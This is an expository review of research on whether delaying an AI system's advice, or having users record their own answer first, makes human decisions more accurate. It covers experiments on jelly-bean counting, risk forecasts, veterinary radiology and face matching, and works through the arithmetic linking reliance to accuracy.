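# Does a slower AI system make its users more accurate? Response delay and algorithmic advice

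## How advice, delay and accuracy are measured

Algorithmic advice is a suggestion that a computer system gives to a person who then makes the decision. Judges consult risk scores when they rule on bail, clinicians consult a system's diagnosis before they choose a treatment, and by one 2021 count more than 55% of human resource leaders in the United States used predictive software in hiring (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*). In experiments, people catch a system's mistakes less often than designers hoped, although catching them is the usual reason given for keeping a person in charge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) summarized earlier research as showing that people with an AI adviser typically outperform people without one, but usually do worse than the adviser alone and frequently accept wrong suggestions, a habit researchers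 call overreliance.

One proposed remedy is to delay the suggestion. Park and colleagues tried this in a 2019 study, hoping that users would form their own view while they waited. Some researchers would go further and have users record an answer before they see any advice. Others suspect that delay mostly changes how good the advice seems. They disagree partly about psychology and partly about what counts as an improvement, and an experiment can easily show one kind of improvement without another.

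For most of the history of computing, researchers treated delay as a drawback. Robert B. Miller of IBM gave the classic statement of this view in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968). He argued that people at a terminal hold the parts of a task in short-term memory and lose them while waiting, so delays of more than two seconds should come only after the user feels that a step is complete. He thought a system that always took ten seconds would break the continuity of thought that hard problems require, though he called his figures "best calculated guesses". Shneiderman (1984), in *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, reviewed the experiments and found that frequent users prefer waits of under a second and get more done with them. But his review also reports that among 100 clerks who assigned telephone circuits, 17% of transactions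 had errors when the computer took 4 seconds to respond, 7% at 12 seconds and 46% at 24 seconds. The clerks still preferred the faster system and completed more correct transactions with it.

In a separate tradition, from design, slowness was a goal. *Slow Technology* (Hallnäs and Redström, 2001) proposed designing for reflection, and *On the Philosophy of Slow Technology* (Hallnäs, 2015) described the programme as a search for "slowness in use" where engineers would normally look for efficiency. This agenda for designers made no prediction about error rates. Research on delayed advice adopts its central idea, that a pause can make room for thought, and tests whether the thought produces more correct answers.

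### The advised decision

In the basic experiment, a person judges a case, receives a suggestion from a real or simulated algorithm, and gives a final answer, which the experimenters compare with the truth. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. In a typical trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rates their confidence in the prediction on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation in ordinary language, and the participant has to pick out the features the AI highlighted, to show that they read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and rates their confidence again. From the two predictions, the experimenters can see who changed their mind and in which direction.

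In other experiments, participants see the case and the advice together, without giving a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this concurrent version, partly because in many real decisions people don't judge the case independently before the system is involved, and partly because people may stick to their first guess.

The tasks are usually ones that an untrained person can attempt. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates, choosing each time from a menu of about ten items. They simulated the AI, which let them decide how often the advice was wrong and on which cases. Experimenters sometimes alter a real model's predictions for the same reason. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict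 whether students would pass a class, then reversed its prediction on 8 of the 36 test cases, choosing cases on which participants probably knew enough to notice the error. The advice that participants saw was therefore right only 58.3% of the time, although the experimenters had told them to expect 85%.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI, so the literature contains little about experts working with tools they know. Twenty of the 22 studies collected a first answer before showing the advice, in at least some of their experiments. This is a sensible way to measure reliance, but requiring a first answer is also a proposed remedy for overreliance. If every participant answers first, an experiment can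 show what a delay adds to that requirement, but not how a delay affects users who don't have to answer first.

### Where a delay can fall

In *Decision Time*, an essay on the ethics of algorithmic speed, Susser (2022) distinguishes the duration of a judgment (how long it takes) from its timing (when the system intervenes). The distinction also applies to advice. A thirty-second delay can come at any of at least three points, and there is little reason to expect the same result from each.

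Participants may be able to see the case while they wait for advice. In one version of the meal task, they looked at the picture for 30 seconds with the message "AI is processing the image" before the suggestion appeared. They had the information they needed to work out an answer during the wait, but were not required to.

A delay before advice may also hide the case, as a loading screen does, so that the user has to work from memory. In the experiments in *A General-Purpose IT Intervention to Improve Human Decision Making*, accuracy rose when the relevant information was present during the delay and fell when it was absent.

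The extra time may also come after the advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the student's record and the AI's prediction together and gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, during which they could not move on. Participants in the longest condition had plenty of time to think, but the prediction was on the screen throughout.

These positions are harder to separate in chatbots, because their answers arrive a few words at a time. Researchers usually measure the time to first token, which is the time between sending a prompt and seeing the start of the reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) set this time to 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then streamed the text at a constant 25 tokens per second. Users first waited with no advice and then read the advice as it appeared, so "a slower chatbot" can mean a longer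 wait before the first words, a slower stream of text, or both.

### Anchoring and the two kinds of thinking

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a value or answer that one has been shown. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Later psychologists added that adjustment takes effort and tends to end at the first plausible answer, which may be reasonable when time is short. In Rastogi and colleagues' formula, a rational user multiplies the odds from the facts of the case, the odds from the advice and the odds from prior belief. An anchored user does the same but first raises the odds from the advice to a power β greater than 1. Suppose the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI's prediction of "pass" deserves odds of 2 to 1, and the user has no prior leaning. The correct conclusion is "fail", by 3 to 2. With β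 = 2 the advice counts as 4 to 1, and the user concludes "pass", by 4 to 3. On this account, a wait before advice helps because users have no anchor yet, while time after advice helps only if they use it to keep adjusting.

The other idea comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a quick, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slower, deliberate kind (System 2). Deliberate thinking takes effort, so people use it sparingly, usually without bad results. Buçinca and colleagues note that quick thinking is often good thinking, since much of an expert's skill consists of recognising patterns at a glance. But users who receive advice seem to form a general impression of the system's competence and apply it to every suggestion, instead of judging each suggestion separately. Interface features that try to interrupt this habit at the moment of decision are called cognitive forcing. They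 are modelled on medical practices such as checklists and the diagnostic time-out, in which a clinician stops before settling on a diagnosis. A forced wait is a feature of this kind, but it cannot make users deliberate, and they may spend a 30-second delay thinking about something else.

### Three outcomes

Decision accuracy is the share of the user's final decisions that are correct. It is presumably the outcome that patients, defendants and employers care about most, and Raees and Papangelis found it used in 16 of their 22 studies. But it doesn't show how the user reached those decisions, and someone who accepts every suggestion from a good system will score well without exercising any judgment.

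Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The rate at which people follow the system does not measure this, as an example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows. In a task with two possible answers, an AI is right in two-thirds of cases, and a user follows it in two-thirds of cases. All the user's decisions are correct if every rejected suggestion is wrong, but only a third are correct if every rejected suggestion is right.

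A stricter measure of appropriate reliance uses only cases where the user's first answer and the advice disagree. It records how often users who started with a wrong answer switched to right advice, and how often users who started with a right answer kept it despite wrong advice. It excludes cases of agreement because a user who already had the right answer, and then saw the system agree, has not meaningfully relied on the system. Half of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used only the simpler approach or some other measure, so two papers that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

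Perceived quality is how accurate, useful or thoughtful the user believes the advice to be. It can change even when the advice does not. On a public French website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that identical texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Ratings can also change without any visible change in behaviour. Tan and colleagues' participants rated answers that began after 2 seconds lower than those that began later, but the logs showed no effect of delay on how they used the chatbot. Trust is also an impression, an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a particular suggestion. Schoeffer and colleagues criticise many studies for using the two words interchangeably.

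### How reliance adds up to accuracy

A short piece of arithmetic connects accuracy with reliance. Rastogi and colleagues derive it for tasks with two possible answers, and in simpler notation it reads:

A = p·r + (1 − p)·c

Here A is decision accuracy, p is the share of advice that is right, r is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and c is the share of correct decisions when the advice is wrong. The first term covers cases where the user correctly follows the system, and the second covers cases where the user correctly departs from it. With two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer, so c is the share of wrong advice rejected. With more options, such as a choice among ten ingredients, c can be lower than that share because a user who rejects wrong advice may then choose a different wrong answer.

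Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and its users accept 90% of its right suggestions and decide correctly in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 72.5%. A designer then adds a delay, and the users become more sceptical. They now decide correctly in 35% of the cases where the system is wrong, but accept only 85% of its right suggestions. Their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.35, which is again 72.5%. The delay has reduced overreliance but left accuracy unchanged, so a researcher could report that it worked or that it did nothing, depending on which of the two they measured.

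The result depends heavily on p. The table applies the same change in behaviour to systems of different quality.

| Share of advice that is right (p) | Accuracy without the delay | Accuracy with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 85% | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

A delay raises accuracy only if the gain in c is more than p/(1 − p) times the loss in r. When p is 75%, the multiplier is 3, so the delay in the example leaves accuracy unchanged because it raises c by 15 points and lowers r by 5. When p is 95%, the multiplier is 19, and c would have to rise by 95 points to offset the same loss in r, which is impossible when it starts at 20%. A delay that raises c without lowering r improves accuracy at any p below 100%, but the improvement shrinks as p rises because there are fewer errors to catch.

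This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use poor advisers. At the 58.3% accuracy of the altered advice in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, the hypothetical delay above would raise decision accuracy by about 3 points. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same delay would lower decision accuracy by 4 points. This calculation is simplified because it holds r and c fixed while p changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on a high-performing system and under-rely on a weak one. Users of a better system may therefore start with a lower c, which gives a delay more room to raise it, but each point gained in c still adds less to decision accuracy.

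In real data too, people can rely more on an AI's advice without becoming more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's predictions more often when explanations accompanied them, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. Participants who saw the most aggressively persuasive explanations took much longer to answer and were no more accurate.

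In the identity, p can describe a subset of a system's output. A system that is right on 95% of all cases may be right on only 60% of those where it reports low confidence, and on that subset the delay in the example would raise accuracy from 62% to 65%. As advisers improve, the case for delaying all their suggestions weakens, but delaying the doubtful ones can still be justified if the system can identify them.

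## The view that waiting helps people form their own answer

A delay raises accuracy if it helps users catch wrong suggestions without leading them to reject many right ones. Proponents of delay expect this because people often know enough to recognise a bad suggestion, but nothing prompts them to use that knowledge when the suggestion arrives together with the case. If the suggestion arrives later, they argue, users have already begun to work out an answer and can compare the two.

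Some evidence supports the premise that users know more than they apply. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which people followed a wrong suggestion when they would have chosen better without help. They also cite research on medical diagnosis, where errors very often come from bias or from combining information badly, and less often from missing knowledge. Interrupting clinicians while they are deciding has apparently improved diagnostic accuracy more than courses that warn them about bias. If this carries over to algorithmic advice, an interface could improve decisions just by giving users a moment to think, without teaching them anything.

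*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of this idea. In their summary of the study, the researchers suggest that slowing an algorithm down may be worthwhile when it is helping someone decide whether a prisoner should get parole. They accept that a word processor should respond quickly, since its designers want satisfied users.

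On this view, the delay gives users time to form their own answer. *Slow Search*, by Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, explored a different kind of slowness, in which a search engine is freed from the usual time limits and can use the extra time to find better results. Park and colleagues varied the algorithm's speed separately from its quality, so any benefit of the wait had to come from how people used it.

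### The jelly-bean studies

Park and colleagues describe their tasks as simple visual recognition. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), who survey experiments on AI-assisted decisions in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, report that the participants judged the number of jelly beans in a picture. Park and colleagues simulated the algorithm and set its accuracy and speed. They ran the studies online and in person, and compared groups that had experienced different response times. A participant who has used only the slow version has no fast version to compare it with, and so has less reason to resent the wait.

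Estimating the number of jelly beans in a picture suits the question well because it takes no training and the true number is known. A longer look should also improve the estimate, since all the information needed is in the picture.

Participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less" when the algorithms were slow. Park's (2020) master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports the same result in the same words. This account is based on the abstracts of the article and the thesis, which give the direction of both effects but not their size, the delays compared, or the number of participants.

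With a delay, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, which suggests that the wait helped them find out how good each algorithm was. If slowness merely made an algorithm seem more careful, they should have followed the bad ones more too. A user who never learns the right answers can judge an algorithm only by comparing its numbers with her own impressions, so the result is roughly what one would expect if waiting strengthened those impressions. However, "somewhat" suggests that the delay changed how much people followed bad algorithms less than it did for good ones, and resisting bad advice was the main reason for wanting a delay.

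Park and colleagues also interviewed the in-person participants. Many had used the wait to reflect on the task and to compare and re-evaluate how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate. Park adds in the thesis that they used the wait to think deliberately.

The interviews are the most direct evidence that the wait did what its proponents hoped, but they can't show that reflection caused the change in behaviour. People in a room with a researcher may also reflect more than online workers, who can look at another window until the answer arrives. Some of the reflection was about the algorithm. A participant who spends the wait wondering how a computer counts jelly beans may change her opinion of the algorithm's abilities without making an estimate of her own.

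Among the dozens of studies in their survey, Lai and colleagues list only two that varied how long the system took to respond: this one and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which used a 30-second wait.

### From waiting to checking

Suppose a user sees a photograph of a jar of beans and has twenty seconds before the algorithm's count appears. She counts the beans along one edge, guesses the number of layers and arrives at about 400. The algorithm's count is 600. Because she has her own estimate, she notices the difference and has a reason to look again. Perhaps she forgot the beans in the middle of the jar, or the algorithm counted reflections in the glass. If 600 had been on the screen from the start, it might well have looked about right to her.

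This account depends on three steps and can fail at any of them. The user has to study the case during the wait and form a hypothesis about the answer. When the advice arrives, she has to compare it with her hypothesis instead of dropping the hypothesis at once. If the two disagree, she has to treat the disagreement as a reason to check rather than as proof that a particular side is wrong.

Whether users who study a case can form a hypothesis depends on the information they have. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes withholding recommendations as a way to make people consider and compare different options. In its general model of such designs, users receive explanatory information from the start, which may direct their attention to what is useful. But in the meal experiment the explanation came with the suggestion, so participants had only the picture for 30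 seconds. Someone who can estimate carbohydrates by eye could use that time to form an answer, but other participants would have had little to go on.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* also objects that withholding the recommendation only partly helps people find new options or discard unlikely ones, because it leaves that work to them. When explanations appear, they cover only the machine's choice, so a user who had been considering another option learns nothing about why it might be better or worse. The paper therefore argues for organising decision support around hypotheses instead of a delayed recommendation.

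There is some evidence that disagreement leads to checking. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through vignettes of medical emergencies and could select an answer before the AI's recommendation appeared. Several later said that a recommendation that didn't match their initial decision had prompted them to reflect on it. Another said the recommendations mostly confirmed what they had already planned. The mechanism implies this too, since a competent user and a good system will agree on most cases and there will be nothing to check.

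Forming an answer first helps people resist bad advice, but the same study suggests it can also lead them to reject good advice. In 203 instances where the recommendation was correct, the final answer matched it 132 times and differed 71 times. The paper reports 51 instances in which participants had selected a wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, and 15 in which they switched to a wrong answer afterwards. Most of the mismatches therefore seem to have come from people keeping an early wrong answer.

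Buçinca and colleagues expected disagreement with the AI to make people curious about its reasons, at least when they had already committed to an answer. But they also cite evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke reactance, meaning resistance to the advice itself, when it contradicts a person's initial idea. Whether a user responds to a gap of 200 jelly beans with curiosity or irritation probably depends on the person and how sure she was, and a designer can't control either by adding a delay.

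In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the belief by moving a slider. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is the hidden rule that produces the outcomes.) The time participants spent on their first belief predicted neither whether they revised it nor by how much. If waiting works by helping people form their own answer, one might have expected those who thought longer beforehand to treat the advice differently.

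This is weak evidence against the mechanism. Participants chose how long to think, so the slow responders may have been the ones who found the question hard. All of them had also stated a belief before the advice arrived. The mechanism requires users to have some view of their own, but that doesn't imply that a view formed in twenty seconds works better than one formed in five.

*Is it auto or manual?* reports two experiments in which participants judged the motion of dots with the help of an algorithm. In the second, the recommendation loaded automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter delay, people looked at the recommendation more often but also disagreed with it more often. If participants could answer without waiting, this is only weak evidence against the view that waiting makes people more independent, because the longer delay would have changed who saw the advice. People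 who had already made up their minds would have answered before it loaded, and those still there after 2.8 seconds would mostly have been unsure and ready to follow it.

A wait might instead help by steadying users' pace. Tan and colleagues describe earlier work on entrainment, in which users match their tempo to the system's. Very short waits hurry them and increase errors, while moderate waits support control. If this is why waiting helps, a delay could improve decisions even among users who formed no hypothesis. Hiding the case during the delay should help separate the two explanations, because users could still keep a steadier pace but would lack the information to form a hypothesis. In the experiments in *A General-Purpose IT Intervention to Improve Human Decision Making*, accuracy fell when the relevant information was absent during the delay, which is easier to explain by hypothesis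 formation.

### Why independent errors help

Proponents of delay have a statistical argument as well as a psychological one. Let the user and the adviser each estimate a number, with errors that average zero and have the same variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the user's error gives no clue to the adviser's, and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average of the two estimates is then

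(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If both typically err by 10 jelly beans (σ = 10) and ρ is 0.8, the average typically errs by about 9.5, which is hardly better than either estimate alone. If ρ is 0.2, the error falls to about 7.7. The average improves, even though neither party counts any better, because one party's overcount more often offsets the other's undercount.

Advice that arrives early raises ρ, the correlation between the user's errors and the algorithm's. Suppose the errors would have been independent, but the user sees the algorithm's answer first and moves her own estimate halfway towards it. The correlation is now about 0.7. If she treats her estimate as independent and averages it with the advice, she counts the advice twice, and three-quarters of her final answer comes from the algorithm. Her typical error is 7.9, compared with 7.1 if she had averaged the advice with the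 estimate she would have made alone. A wait before advice is supposed to prevent this.

The argument weakens when the adviser is more accurate than the user. If the adviser's typical error is 4, the user's is 10, and the errors are independent, a plain average of their estimates has a typical error of √((16 + 100)/4), or 5.4, so the user would have done better to copy the algorithm. The table shows how the final error depends on the weight a user gives to her own estimate, when her typical error is 10 and the errors are independent.

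| Weight on the user's own estimate | Adviser's error is 4 | Adviser's error is 10 | Adviser's error is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (copies the adviser) | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 75% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 100% (ignores the adviser) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With the good adviser, the best weight on the user's own estimate is about 14%, and any weight above 28% makes her less accurate than the algorithm alone. Even double counting helps her here, because it lowers that weight from 50% to 25% and reduces her error from 5.4 to 3.9. More generally, when two sources have independent errors, a plain average beats the better source only if the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. Independence is therefore most valuable when the two sources are about equally accurate. When the adviser is much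 better, the user's independent estimate still helps a little, provided that she gives it little weight.

On this account, the change that Park and colleagues found is in the right direction. Users of a good algorithm gain by moving up the first column, from 50% towards 25%, and users of a bad one gain by moving down the last column. To do either, they need some idea of whether their algorithm is good or bad.

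In yes-or-no decisions, where there are no estimates to average, a user's independent answer helps by making disagreement informative. For example, an algorithm might be right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and a user working alone on 700. If their errors are independent, she is right on 105 of the algorithm's 150 mistakes and wrong on 255 of its 850 correct answers. The algorithm is therefore wrong on 29% of the 360 cases where they disagree and 7% of the cases where they agree. Without her own answer, she could not tell which of the algorithm's answers were more likely to be among the 15% that are wrong.

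Disagreement reveals fewer mistakes if the same cases mislead both the user and the algorithm. Neither can see a bean hidden behind other beans, however long the delay. Disagreement also doesn't help a user who is only guessing. At 50% accuracy, she would disagree with the algorithm on half of all cases, and the algorithm would be wrong on 15% of those, the same rate as when they agree.

Even in the favourable example, the algorithm is right in 71% of the disagreements. A user who always kept her own answer would be right 70% of the time, compared with 85% if she always accepted the algorithm's. She can beat the algorithm only if, after checking, more than half of the suggestions she rejects are wrong.

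In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people fell well short of that standard. The experiment examined how people's self-image, and how they appear to others, affect their use of AI advice. Participants judged images and could revise an answer when the AI disagreed with it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The treated group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. Each such substitution lowers expected accuracy by about 60 points, and 4.5% of 60 is 2.7 points, which matches the drop the experiment found (to 78.2% correct).

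The treatment had no significant effect on the accuracy of first answers or on how long people took to give them. Participants lost accuracy later, when they deliberately overrode an AI whose accuracy they knew, which the study attributes to concern about their image. The study did not test delay, but a delay that led users to keep more of their own weak answers, for whatever reason, would reduce accuracy in the same way.

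The dot-motion task shows how waiting could help. People working alone were right on about 95% of the easier trials and 55% of the harder ones, while the algorithm was right on 70% of both. If the two kinds of trial were equally common, someone who always relied on herself would score 75%, and someone who always followed the algorithm would score 70%. Someone who relied on herself for the easy trials and the algorithm for the hard ones would score 82.5%. To do that, she would have to look at the dots before deciding whether to follow the algorithm, and a delay could give her time to look.

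### What later papers made of the result

Later researchers have often described the 2019 study's result more strongly than its title and abstract do. Buçinca and colleagues justified their own wait condition by "prior work that a slow algorithm improves user's accuracy". In 2026 Tan and colleagues cited the study, together with another, for the claim that well-framed delays can improve decision quality and help people tell correct advice from incorrect. But the study's title refers to users' assessments of the algorithm's accuracy, and its abstract refers to how far users followed the algorithm. Neither mentions the share of final judgments that were correct, or how close the estimates came to the true number.

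Accuracy probably improved in the jelly-bean task, since people who follow a good algorithm more and a bad one less should usually get closer to the truth, as the table suggests. But if the "bad" algorithm was still more accurate than most participants were on their own, those who followed it less may have become less accurate.

A delay could also make users more accurate while increasing their overreliance, because people who follow a good algorithm more often may also accept more of its mistakes. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and a delay leads users to accept 90% of its right suggestions instead of 80%, but to reject only 20% of its wrong ones instead of 40%. Decision accuracy rises from 76% to 83%, but users catch half as many of the system's errors, even though the delay was meant to help them catch more.

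The result for algorithms also doesn't show whether waiting helps people judge individual suggestions. A participant might correctly conclude during the wait that an algorithm is generally good, but then follow it on every picture, including those where it is badly wrong. To show that waiting helps people tell right advice from wrong, an experiment has to compare how often they accept right and wrong suggestions from the same algorithm.

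Finally, results from counting jelly beans may not apply to decisions such as parole. Lai and colleagues warn that findings from artificial tasks may not carry over to real applications, and that findings about reliance at low stakes may not hold at high stakes. They also distinguish tasks in which AI emulates something people do well, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which it discovers patterns that people may miss. In the second kind, the correct answer depends on events or processes outside the person judging. Extra time lets a participant count more beans, but a parole board can't see whether a prisoner will reoffend by studying the file for longer. On some tasks of this kind, such as spotting deceptive reviews, people working alone do little better than chance. A hypothesis formed during the wait would then give them almost nothing to check the advice against, however long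 the wait.

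## The view that people must state an answer before seeing advice

Some researchers think a delay is too weak a remedy because users may spend it on something else, such as email, instead of working out an answer. They think the system should withhold its suggestion until users have recorded their own answer. They agree that independent judgment is valuable but doubt that people will exercise it unless they have to.

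A required answer has a similar weakness, because the user can enter the first thing that occurs to her just to reach the advice. But her answer is still recorded, so she and the experimenters can later compare it with the advice.

### From the first answer to the final one

The team quiz in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) follows the usual sequence. A moderator reads part of a question, and the human players agree on a guess without help. Nobody tells them whether it is right. They then see their AI teammates' guesses and explanations. They can keep their own guess, adopt an AI teammate's, or come up with a new one, and only this final answer counts towards their score.

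Withholding the result of the first guess matters because players who learned they were wrong would have a reason to switch that had nothing to do with the advice. The scoring rule is less helpful because the first guess earns nothing, so teams have little reason to work hard on it.

The first answer shows how accurate people are alone, and it also lets researchers measure reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. For choices, researchers use the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

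weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 400 jelly beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 450 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. This measure is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close, because a tiny revision then looks like a large response.

Researchers can also add stages to separate the effects of different parts of the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual logic puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a rationale written by a language model. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

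Everyone in the puzzle study answered before seeing advice, so the study shows how advice changed their answers but not whether answering first improved their decisions. Testing that requires an experiment in which some people answer first and others see the advice first.

### What commitment does

Answering first should protect people from anchoring on the advice, but it gives them another anchor, their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision. People are reluctant to waste effort they have already spent (the sunk cost effect), and they favour evidence that they were right (confirmation bias). They also tend to feel more regret after a reversal, even when it improved the outcome.

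*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) cites research in which people typically moved only 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. That is too little if the adviser is much more accurate than they are, though it is sensible if the adviser is much less accurate.

In Joaquin's own experiment, answering first removed most of the benefit of advice. The 183 online workers played venture capitalists and estimated start-ups' chances of success from four ratings. The advice was the true probability, although Joaquin told participants that the adviser was 80% accurate. People without advice missed by 20.7 percentage points on average. Those who saw the advice together with the ratings missed by 12.7, but those who answered first and then revised missed by 18.6, which was not significantly better than having no advice. Because the advice was always right,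 nobody could gain by resisting it, so the experiment measured the harm of committing to an answer first but not the benefit.

Older studies with human advisers, which Joaquin reviews, had mixed results on whether it is better to answer before or after seeing advice. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) found the highest accuracy among people who made a choice before hearing the advice, but the advisers knew no more than the people they advised. Rader and colleagues (2015) asked people to guess ages from photographs and found about the same accuracy in both orders. When the advice was close to what most people would have guessed, those who saw it first ended up further from it than those who answered first, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. When the advice was extreme, those who saw it first ended up closer to it.

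### Forecasts of risk

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early comparison between answering before seeing algorithmic advice and seeing the advice first. Each online participant assessed 40 people, estimating either the risk that a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or the risk that a borrower would default. The defendant task had 1,156 participants and the borrower task 732, spread over six conditions. Each estimate scored 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so a perfect estimate scored 1.

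| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Advice shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered first did slightly better than people who saw the advice at once, and both groups did worse than the algorithm. Their first estimates, made without advice on the case, were almost as accurate as those of people who had it. About 70% of their advantage over the group with no advice was already present in these first estimates. Green and Chen think that seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases had trained them. A wait might train people in the same way, but only if they made an estimate in their heads and checked it.

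The two orders differ by only 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. Green and Chen report the difference as significant in both tasks, but an effect of 0.03 could hardly reach significance with the 386 people in the two defendant groups unless the test counted each of their roughly 15,000 estimates as separate evidence. One person's estimates tend to resemble each other, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. Fogliato and other co-authors also ran a similar experiment in 2021 and detected no difference between the orders.

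Participants who answered first relied on the algorithm no more when its estimates were good than when they were bad. But answering first did reduce the racial disparity in how they departed from its estimates. Participants who saw the advice immediately departed from it in a harsher direction for Black defendants than for white defendants, by 2.3 percentage points on average. Among those who answered first, the gap was 0.6 points.

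### Experts who rarely change their minds

In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues compared the orders again, this time with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and eight saw it only after completing their own. Those eight then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the ones that differed from the AI's.

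Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate advice and 90% for those who answered first, compared with 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%.

The results are more informative for findings that radiologists seldom dispute. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its advice immediately were right 96% of the time, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the two groups were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. Answering first seems to have made radiologists less influenced by both good and bad advice, although the difference for bad advice is within the margin of error.

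Fogliato and colleagues also looked for anchoring directly. The interface flagged a finding with a red triangle once the AI's confidence reached 60%, and they checked whether radiologists' answers jumped at that point. The chance of reporting a finding rose there by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the advice immediately and by 11 among those who answered first, a significant difference. But those who answered first changed too few answers after seeing the flags for the flags to explain all of the 11-point rise, so some of the 24-point rise probably has another cause too.

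Going back over 33 findings is tedious, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that users might review only those on which they disagree with the AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Their 86 non-specialist participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Each judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer on the screen, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

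Participants were right on 93.2% of pairs when they answered first and about 92.3% when they saw the advice immediately. The difference was not significant, though answers were more accurate in both cases than without advice.

This version of answering first helped people benefit from the AI's right answers but made them worse at avoiding its mistakes, the reverse of what supporters of answering first would expect. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report imply that, on pairs the AI got right, people were correct 95.7% of the time when they answered first and 94.0% with immediate advice. On pairs it got wrong, they were correct 62% of the time when they answered first and 72% with immediate advice.

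Part of the explanation is that people made the same mistake as the AI on 26% of the pairs it got wrong, and because there was no disagreement, the system showed them nothing. On the other 74% they started with the right answer, but they gave it up 16% of the time after seeing that the AI disagreed. They also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the AI offered the right one. Even people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident in it than people who ended up with a wrong answer.

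Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the design can reduce overreliance, because people who saw the advice after answering followed it less often than people who saw it from the start. This comparison is misleading, since the design showed advice only to people whose answers already differed from it. The AI was also wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so a few unusual faces could have produced the results for its mistakes.

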